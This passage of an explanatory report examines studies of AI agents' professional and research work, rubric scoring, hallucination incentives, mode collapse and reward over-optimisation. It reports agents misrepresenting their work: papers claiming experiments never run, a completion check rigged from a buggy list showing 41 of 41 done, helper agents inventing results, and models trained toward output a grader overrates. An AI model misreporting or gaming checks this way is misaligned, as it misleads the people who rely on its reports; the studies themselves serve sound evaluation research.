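The kinds of error changed as models became more capable. Weaker models mostly missed the relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often submitted work that missed a requirement, sometimes because the requirement was hidden in the files. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors remained common at every level of capability.

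These figures are shares of each group's errors, so they don't mean that stronger models overlook more requirements than weaker ones. As the basic errors disappear, other errors make up more of what remains. These take a reviewer more work to catch. A reviewer can notice an empty file in seconds, but to see that a presentation ignores a spending limit someone mentioned in one of 3,500 emails, the reviewer has to know about the email or find it.

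### Why two thirds of a rubric can be worth nothing

GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows how unusable work can receive a respectable score. Suppose a rubric for the experiment gave equal weight to six criteria: asking a useful question, choosing suitable models, writing working code, recording the results, giving the models enough room to answer, and drawing a correct conclusion. A report like GPT-6 Astra's could meet only the first four and still score 67%.

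The manager could not use the report, because its main conclusion would be false and more than a fifth of the data would be missing. Someone would have to raise the limit, rerun the experiment and rewrite the findings. The crowded graph might also score 67% on its own rubric, but a designer could perhaps fix it in a few minutes by deleting things. Two outputs with the same score can therefore need very different amounts of work before they are usable.

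Sometimes an omission makes an otherwise correct answer dangerous to rely on. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that she would meet this condition on either date.

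The agent did not tell her that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027. If a buyer pulled out and the sale was delayed, she could lose the exclusion without knowing about the deadline. The agent would score two out of three on a rubric with separate items for comparing the dates, applying the rule and warning about the deadline.

Long rubrics are also hard to meet in full because the chances of missing each requirement compound. If a model had an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 in about 3% of its attempts (0.84²⁰). *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in scientific research. The researchers asked scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose a follow-up to one of their own papers and list what it would have to include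 to succeed. Nine agents then wrote papers on 15 of these proposals, having seen all the conditions. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 84% of the conditions, but none of the 135 papers met all of them.

The zero partly reflects strict record-keeping requirements. Of the 135 papers, 128 had inadequate files or records, which could mean that the agent had not saved a dated plan before running its experiments. An automated judge graded the papers, and Lee and colleagues did not test any papers by human scientists the same way. Some human papers would probably fail too, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human code they saw.

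But missing records are only part of the explanation, because 83 of the papers also missed the scientific targets. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the rule to count papers that met at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra had four out of 15, and five of the nine agents had none.

### Research judged by the people who asked the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent each team's research question without the paper, so it could not look up the answer. A member of each team then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

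One question was about personas, the characters that a language model can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives a new kind of data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to powerful processors. It worked in OpenClaw, a harness that can run models from different companies.

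The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". He thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and settled on its interpretation after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data paper, found that its agent had tested a few possible warning signals, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work.

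Both reviewers also saw no real contribution and complained about the writing. Africa said his paper was so dense and full of qualifications that it obscured what the agent had done. Kirgis and colleagues had already asked for a more readable version because they could not follow the first drafts. The papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference could have rejected them without review.

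The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired problems on rented machines and wrote literature reviews that impressed both authors. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the work went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty.

The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining days defending a negative result. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

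Two rejections are limited evidence, for several reasons. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been unsympathetic to a different approach. The agents also had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Conference reviews are also unreliable in general. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

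But scores of 1 and 2 are not borderline, and the weaknesses were not specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. That agent found a better, real-world dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reached a similar conclusion from a narrower test, in which agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a training method that people had devised.

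The two studies of research papers seem to disagree about the agents' honesty. Kirgis and colleagues searched the records for hidden or misrepresented experiments and found none in the final papers. The agents had begun with more exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Lee and colleagues concluded that 114 of their 135 papers failed an integrity check. In 68 of them, the agent claimed to have done work that it had not. All 15 papers by Opus 4.8, the model that Kirgis and colleagues used, failed the check.

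The definitions account for some of this, since a paper could fail Lee and colleagues' check because its text did not match its code, a mismatch that might come from carelessness. Supervision may explain more. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, a main agent delegated work to helpers and had instructions to check their reports. It caught five invented or misrepresented results before they reached the papers.

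One of Lee and colleagues' examples shows how an unchecked mistake can become a false claim. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of formula at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then built a completion check from the program's list instead of the original plan. The check showed that 41 of 41 experiments had finished, although four planned experiments had never started. Newer models did better on integrity overall, and GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers.

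### Tasks that researchers hand over at work

Whole research papers are a severe test, and few employers would delegate that much at once. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) covers smaller jobs that OpenAI's own researchers gave to agents. It estimates that in October the agents completed without any help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

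Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. One plausible reason is that a training run constantly produces measurements that show whether something is wrong, while the software for running a model has to fit into a large existing system whose constraints may not all be written down.

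These are a company's estimates of how well its own products work, and they depend on what people choose to delegate. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. They may also delegate harder tasks, which lowers it. A task that an agent finished after one correction would not count as unaided, though it might still have saved hours. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so people evidently rely heavily on agents even with a success rate below half.

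### Ability, context and taste

A reviewer may reject work because the model could not do any better, because nobody gave it information that the reviewer had, or because the reviewer would have done it differently. The stated reason often fits more than one of these explanations. When Opus 4.8 split the long warnings in the C++ program, it may have failed to predict how that could cause trouble later, it may have lacked the maintainer's knowledge of how the program was likely to change, or the maintainer may have been stricter than most.

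Maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. Yet they judged these changes to be, on average, about 90% of the way to acceptable, so the last few corrections seem to depend a lot on the reviewer's taste. Dividing by 0.68, the share of human changes they accepted, removes this effect only if maintainers are equally fussy about code by people and by models. They may be fussier about models' code if it contains patterns they dislike, and METR's adjustment would then count part of that dislike as a lack of ability.

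Missing context also matters. Artificial Analysis worked out how many files a model had to read to meet each requirement in AA-Briefcase. The stronger models met about 55% of the requirements that depended only on the prompt, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Searching through files therefore made the work harder, but these models also missed nearly half of the requirements that needed no files. Some of those misses may not be failures of ability, because an expert may have expected something that seemed too obvious to put in the prompt, as a jeweller expects sound prongs.

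Letting the reviewer comment and the model try again would help separate these causes. If a sentence of explanation fixed the problem, the model probably lacked information or guessed wrongly about the reviewer's preferences. If several rounds of comments did not fix it, the model more likely lacked the ability.

Kirgis and colleagues came closest to this. Their agents could request reviews from other models, and those reviews raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made, including the one about the hand-picked traits. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. They did not start again with a better design, although they had the time and money. This suggests they lacked more than information. But the reviews listed the serious objections among many trivial ones, and neither Africa nor Nguyen told an agent which objections mattered while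 it could still change the paper.

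## Mathematical arguments about what training rewards

Reviewers can identify flaws in a model's work but can seldom explain why the model produced them. Researchers who use mathematical arguments look for the cause in what training rewards. They work out which model would score best on the quantity that training optimizes, then check whether that model would do expert work. If it would not, more of the same training cannot close the gap, because it only brings a model closer to that flawed optimum. These arguments can identify structural limits, but only in the best-scoring model. A real model may fall far short of that optimum, and its developers may have trained it on several quantities at once.

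### Imitating good and mediocre work

Suppose a passage in the training data is followed by continuation i a fraction fᵢ of the time, and the model gives that continuation probability pᵢ. Pretraining penalises each token by −log p, so the average penalty is −Σ fᵢ log pᵢ, which is lowest when every pᵢ equals fᵢ. The model with the lowest average penalty therefore reproduces the mix of text in its training data.

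For example, suppose that 30% of the reports in a collection end with a sharp conclusion and 70% with a bland one, and treat each conclusion as a single token. A model that gives the sharp conclusion a probability of 30% has an average penalty of about 0.61. A model that gives it 90% would produce the better conclusion more often, but its average penalty is 1.64. Pretraining would push the second model back toward the bland conclusion, and a larger collection with the same mix would only make the estimate of 30% more precise.

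The ideal imitator writes the sharp conclusion three times in ten, as its sources did. Its pieces have the same average quality as the sources and vary just as much, so the common inference that a language model's output must be average doesn't hold.

The mix also depends on the context. Suppose that 10% of reports are excellent, and that half of the excellent ones, but only 2% of the others, begin with a precise statement of the problem. Of the reports that begin this way, 0.05/(0.05 + 0.018), or about 74%, are excellent. A model that has learned these frequencies will usually continue a precise beginning with excellent work, which is one reason a good prompt helps. But a prompt can help in this way only if excellent work has recognizable features that the prompt can imitate, and it doesn't give the model a way to surpass the best writers in the collection.

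*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from. The researchers trained small language models on Lichess chess games between players below a certain rating. The models saw the moves and result of each game, but no other information about which moves were good. When the temperature was set close to zero, so that a model almost always played its most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

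The low temperature acts as a majority vote. For example, two of five players facing the same position might find the best move, while the other three each make a different mistake. A model that matches them plays the best move 40% of the time and each mistake 20% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time. If different players find the best move in different positions, the model can outplay all five over a whole game.

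This requires a low temperature and players whose mistakes differ. At the ordinary temperature, the model's expected result is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's. If three of the five players had made the same mistake, the low-temperature model would have made it every time.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and think this is the reason. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player.

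Majority voting should help with professional work such as bookkeeping, where many people know the right answer and their occasional mistakes differ. It is less likely to produce excellent work, because a vote also removes the good idea that only one person in fifty would have had. Votes are easy to count in chess because players who find the same move write down the same symbols. Counting is harder in other fields. Two designers with the same idea, for example, will describe it in different words, and the most likely wording is often a stock phrase. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

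The imitation argument applies fully only to base models. Training with checkable rewards reinforces correct answers whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote, so the reward does not limit the model to the level of its sources.

### Why models guess

Sometimes the training data contain no pattern to imitate. A person's name does not reveal their birthday, so a model that has not read the date can only guess or decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on how often a base model will hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, even if its training text contains no falsehoods.

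Their proof links writing to a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. When every question has V valid answers and E wrong ones, the result is:

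error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from the real frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities can lower the penalty.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misjudges 10% of the statements and δ is 0.01, it must answer wrongly at least about 18% of the time (0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01).

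For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a minimum error rate can also be estimated from the training data. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, for a collection of N examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the 20% bound to about 8%. With 100 million, it is only 1.5 points.

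Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to the rest, and never hallucinate. Its δ would be large because it would imitate human text poorly, but post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration in that sense.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of guessing to the way people score models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an honest refusal. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, an agent that explains why it could not fix a bug scores the same as one that breaks the program.

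Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the instructions. A model whose answer has probability c of being right then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 90% confidence it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points, so it should answer.

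The same incentive exists when a model produces a deliverable. A freelancer who can't read a measurement on a client's sketch would ask about it or mark it as uncertain. If an unfinished drawing gets no credit, a model scores better by inventing a plausible measurement, since the grader may not notice. Kalai and colleagues point out that hedging, omitting doubtful details and asking questions also signal uncertainty, and that pass-or-fail grading gives no credit for them.

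AA-Omniscience, a test of specialised knowledge, measures how often models guess. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and cases where the model declines to answer.

In autumn 2026, guessing rates among leading models ranged from 4% for two Gemini 4 models (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*) to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). All of these models went through pretraining and lack some rare facts, so the almost 15-fold difference suggests that pretraining doesn't settle how often a finished model guesses. It also suggests that developers have considerable control over guessing, whether or not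 they intend the result. A model with 1.7 billion parameters has a rate of only 8%, so declining to answer doesn't require much knowledge.

However, a lower hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are more reliable. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model answers 80 correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 8. Another answers 40 correctly and 6 wrongly, and declines 54. Their hallucination rates are 60% (12 of the 20 questions not answered correctly) and 10% (6 of 60), but 13% of each model's answers are wrong.

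Claude Fable 5.2 resembles the first of these models. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, the highest of any model. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. The net score takes off only one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5, so the model that guesses least doesn't score best. A hospital might prefer t = 0.99, which could favor a different model.

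Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra.

Some scoring has begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not hallucinating. Artificial Analysis goes further in its version of a legal benchmark, which gives no credit to a document that meets every item in the rubric but contains a serious hallucination.

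### Familiar phrasing and single answers

Imitation preserves the variety of human answers as well as their mediocrity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. They prove that this chance differs between a model and its human sources by at most √K, where K is the amount by which the model's average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one. If K is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. A good imitator should therefore be about as varied as the people it imitates, so diversity collapse, the narrowing that researchers have measured in assistants, probably has another cause.

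In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of variety in model outputs to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters have this typicality bias, preference training will reward a familiar answer more than an equally good unfamiliar one.

The size of the effect depends on how training balances the reward against staying close to the base model. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, and r(y) its reward. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the base model (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). A small β makes it cheap to move away. The model that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability

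p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

Now suppose that the reward is the answer's true quality q(y) plus a small bonus for likely text, α log p₀(y). Since e^((α/β) log p₀(y)) is p₀(y)^(α/β), the formula becomes

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β)

The base model's probabilities are now raised to a power greater than one, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. The last factor is the same for two answers of equal quality, so it doesn't affect which one the model prefers.

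Suppose a base model uses a stock phrase 60% of the time and an equally good but fresher one 40% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and the stock phrase's share rises to 0.6⁶/(0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶), or 92%. The raters' preference was slight, but a reader who sees hundreds of the model's texts will meet the stock phrase almost every time. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because the reward model would only learn the bias more accurately.

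Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias in a public dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, people tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and neither result is plausibly due to chance.

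But two equally correct answers may differ in other ways, such as clarity. Clear writing is often predictable, so part of the apparent bias could be a sensible preference for clarity. The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. They are good evidence that raters favour typical text, but not good evidence of how much a given company's training amplifies that preference.

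The main reply to this argument is that the fresher phrase has become rare but has not disappeared. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for five answers with a probability for each. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, whereas their method tends to produce something like the base model's whole range. In creative writing, it made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This suggests that typicality bias affects what the model writes by default more than what it is able to write, although someone still has to choose the best of the five.

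Training on a reward with no typicality bias can still produce a single kind of answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses the same formula to compare any two answers. After training, the odds of one answer over another are the base model's odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. If two answers start out equally likely, one scores 0.1 higher, and β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

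This can turn a slight preference among raters into nearly uniform output. If 55% of raters prefer a formal letter and 45% a friendly one, the usual formula for preferences puts the two letters' scores 0.2 apart. A model that was equally likely to write either letter before training would then write the formal one 88% of the time with β = 0.1, and 98% of the time with β = 0.05.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents such a collapse. If the base model gives every answer some probability, then so does the trained model. Both this result and the earlier one are correct, despite seeming to contradict each other, because they define collapse differently. This proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero, and no user will ever see an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³.

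Researchers disagree about what to change. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field has neglected alternatives to the standard KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the most obvious alternative, reversing the two models in the penalty, can also lead the trained model to concentrate on one answer. They prefer to change the reward, adding a bonus for good answers that are unlikely under the base model, so that all answers above a chosen score become equally probable. In their tests on language and chemistry models, this change improved both quality and diversity. If that result holds more widely, training favors a single answer because of today's usual objective and settings, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

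A user could also try to get around the narrow default by asking for the other kind of letter, but strong one-sided training may make this less effective. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual freedom over loyalty to the group. As training went on, the models became worse at answering from the opposite side when instructed to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed that side. Further training on this identification task alone restored much of the ability. The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, whereas companies use mixed training, so it does not show that commercial assistants have lost this ability.

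### Qualities that the reward leaves out

A checkable reward gives no information about qualities that its test does not measure. Suppose a coding agent writes two changes, one short and clear and the other so tangled that the program's next update will take somebody an extra day. If both changes pass all the tests, both earn a reward of 1.

When two answers have the same reward, d is zero and e^(d/β) is 1, so training leaves their odds relative to each other the same as in the base model. Suppose the base model writes clear, working code 5% of the time, tangled but working code 45% of the time, and code that fails the rest of the time. Perfect training on the tests would eliminate the failures, leaving 10% clear code and 90% tangled code. Tangled code would still be nine times as common as clear code, and neither more training nor a different β would change this ratio. This is consistent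 with METR's finding that maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests.

The argument assumes that readability has no effect on whether code passes. It might have some, because an agent working on a long task has to read and build on its own code, and clear code should be easier to build on correctly. Training on longer tasks could then reward clarity indirectly. But the agent would learn to write code that it can follow, which a human maintainer may not be able to follow.

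Training can reward an omitted quality by having human raters or an automated judge score it directly. This replaces a narrow test with a broader but less accurate one, and strong training on an inaccurate reward can make the work worse, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. The formula for p(y) shows how this happens.

Imagine three ways to write a report. A careful report has a true quality of 0.8 and a hasty one has 0.3, and the judge scores both correctly. A padded report, full of confident headings and impressive charts, has a true quality of only 0.2, but the judge gives it 0.9. The base model seldom writes padded reports. Lowering β makes the training stronger:

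| Training | Careful | Hasty | Padded | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| β = 0.1 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.02 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

At first, training replaces hasty reports with careful ones, and the score and the true quality rise together. Then it begins to favour the padded reports that the judge overrates. The score keeps rising while the quality falls below where it started, so a developer who watched only the score would have no reason to stop training.

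The judge in this example is wrong about only one kind of report, which makes up 1% of the base model's output, so it would do very well in an ordinary accuracy test. Training is a much harder test of the judge because it shifts the model's output toward whatever the judge overrates. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge had a milder version of this problem when it overrated newer models' deliverables, although nobody had trained those models against it.

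Some users think they can see over-optimisation in current products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misses what the user wanted. He writes that it seems very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly". The argument predicts this behaviour, but the evidence is the impressions of users, who cannot see what reward OpenAI used. An unclear request or a badly designed harness could look much the same to them.

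Developers can reduce the problem by using a rubric as the reward. A rubric breaks quality into separate requirements, which gives the judge narrower questions that are easier to answer correctly than "Is this good?". It can also include qualities that tests miss. Suppose passing the tests is now worth 0.7 and readability 0.3, so that clear working code scores 0.3 more than tangled working code. With β = 0.1, the odds of clear code improve by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its share of the working code rises from 10% to 69%. Such a large change from one added item suggests that the readability gap is a limit of training on tests alone.

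The calculation assumes that the judge recognises readable code. If the judge scores long comments as clear, training will produce long comments. A rubric also covers only what its author thought to include, which is why Mazeika and colleagues gave up on theirs. Careful rubrics take a long time to write. Cognition's maintainers could spend over 40 hours on each of 150 test tasks, but training may need many thousands of tasks. Developers can have a model write the rubrics, but the training then depends on that model's standard of good work.

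Rubrics can even reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, and only WildBench gave any credit for uncertainty. It uses a model to grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. To avoid this, a rubric for training would need an explicit penalty for invented facts and a judge able to find them.

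### From ideal models to real ones

All the formulas for preference training and checkable rewards describe where training would end if it ran perfectly. Developers stop early, often because they notice the output getting worse, so a model may never reach the last row of the table. The formulas also require that each answer's probability can be adjusted independently. A network can't do this because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on legal questions may change how it writes poems. These interactions could lessen or worsen the predicted effects, and the theorems don't establish which.

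The size of these effects depends on numbers that companies rarely publish. With the same typicality bias of α = 0.5, the stock phrase in the earlier example would rise from 60% to 92% if β were 0.1, but only to 69% if β were 0.5. An outsider who knows neither the reward nor β can predict the direction of the change but little else. Companies also combine several rewards and stages of training, and one stage may undo part of another's effect.

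The bound on guessing is limited in a different way, because it is strongest for facts like birthdays, which are independent of each other and follow no pattern. Much professional knowledge isn't like that. A tax adviser who knows the principle behind a rule can often work out how it applies to a case she has never seen, and a model may be able to do the same. It is hard to say what share of the facts in a legal brief or an engineering plan are as arbitrary as birthdays, so the bound gives no error rate for such work.

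These arguments also depend on how they define an error. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one such as a new, correct proof. Kalai and colleagues replaced this definition with a general division into valid statements and errors, but they still judge an answer only from the prompt and the reply. They acknowledge that this leaves out misunderstandings, such as an answer about mobile phones when the user meant landlines. Many of the rejected deliverables similarly missed something the client expected but had not written down.

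The simplest versions of these arguments ignore that an agent can look things up and run programs. Search can supply a missing birthday, and a test can expose a wrong guess before anyone else sees it. But Kalai and colleagues show that their scoring argument still holds, because an agent whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing if the grader does not penalise wrong answers. Tools may give an agent a better chance of doing good work, but they don't change which work scores highest under this reward or the others.

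## Experiments on how training changes prose

The mathematical arguments predict which way training pushes a model, but only experiments can measure how far. Fiction suits these experiments because no program can check whether a story is good, yet experienced readers agree about many faults. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 trained writers and 516 general readers compare pairs of short passages. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the writers' agreement about quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, while the general readers' was about 0.1. Researchers can also train the same model on different text and check whether readers' judgments change.

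Comparisons between finished models and published authors can't isolate a cause in this way, but they do show which faults need explaining.

### Faults in model fiction

Critics of model fiction usually mention clichés, overwritten sentences and needless explanation. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

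In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied how stories are built rather than how they are worded. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With the originals, the set came to 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time.

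| Feature of the story | Models | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The ending turns on understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions directly | 8% | 29% |

A narrator who states the lesson of a story leaves no subtext for the reader to find. The models' stories are tidy because they follow a single plot and end in acceptance. The figures on emotion are more surprising. Writing teachers tell students to show feelings instead of naming them, and the models do this far more than published authors. A tightening chest may convey fear once, but it becomes a cliché when every frightened character has one.

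The models' plots also resemble each other. Russell and colleagues measured how unusual each story's combination of features was. Of the six stories written to each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

These differences are not necessarily faults. More than half of the human stories had no subplots either. The human stories had also been accepted by an editor and published in a book, whereas each model wrote a single draft. A model did the classifying, although people who checked 240 of its answers mostly agreed with it. Russell and colleagues found their questions by looking for contrasts between the sources, so the list is a poor guide to what human and model stories have in common.

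Improving the sentences in machine-written stories doesn't remove the narrative differences between them and human stories. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés, redundant exposition and purple prose in 278 of its own stories. A program that identifies machine-written stories from their narrative features alone scored 95.5 out of 100 before the edits and 93.9 after.

### Predictable sentences

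Professional authors also choose less predictable words than models do. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measures this with −log p, the penalty that developers use in pretraining. The test gives a model a *New Yorker* story up to a certain sentence and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the author's next sentence. The model then writes its own continuation with the same number of tokens, and the test records those probabilities too.

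The author's sentence had a penalty 2.1 to 3.9 times as high as that of the model's own sentence, depending on the model. For example, if the model's tokens had an average penalty of 1, or a probability of about 37% each, a ratio of 3 would mean the author's tokens had a probability of about 5% each.

Part of this gap comes from the method. A model picks its words according to its own probabilities, so it tends to assign higher probability to its own text than to text by anyone else. Sui therefore measured how much the preceding story raises the probability of each continuation, which removes the advantage of wording that is common everywhere. On this measure, too, the models' sentences followed more closely from the preceding story. The correction is incomplete because the model also used that story to choose its words, but Sui reports that a check with a separate scoring model supported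 the design.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions is more useful for identifying causes. After post-training, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and from 2.2 to 3.3 in a small Olmo 3 model. It barely changed in Llama 3.1 or Mistral Small, so post-training doesn't always make a model's prose more predictable.

The evidence that predictability makes the prose worse is weaker. Sui scored the passages with a model trained on experts' preferences and found that less predictable text tended to score higher. The correlation was about 0.07 for human-written sentences and 0.11 for the models'. Sui calls this link strong, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. Very unpredictable text can also be gibberish, and in about a third of the tests on human text, quality rose with unpredictability only up to a point and then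 fell.

### Where variety is lost

To find out when in training a model's answers become alike, researchers need copies of the model from every stage. Companies rarely release these, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its Olmo 3 models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these models (each with about 7 billion parameters) on 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to stories. The study collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart they were in meaning using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers.

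All 13 models come from the same base model, which the Institute developed along three lines. It trained the Think line on 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, then on preferences and checkable rewards. The Instruct line had the same kinds of training, with examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero line had only the training on rewards. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

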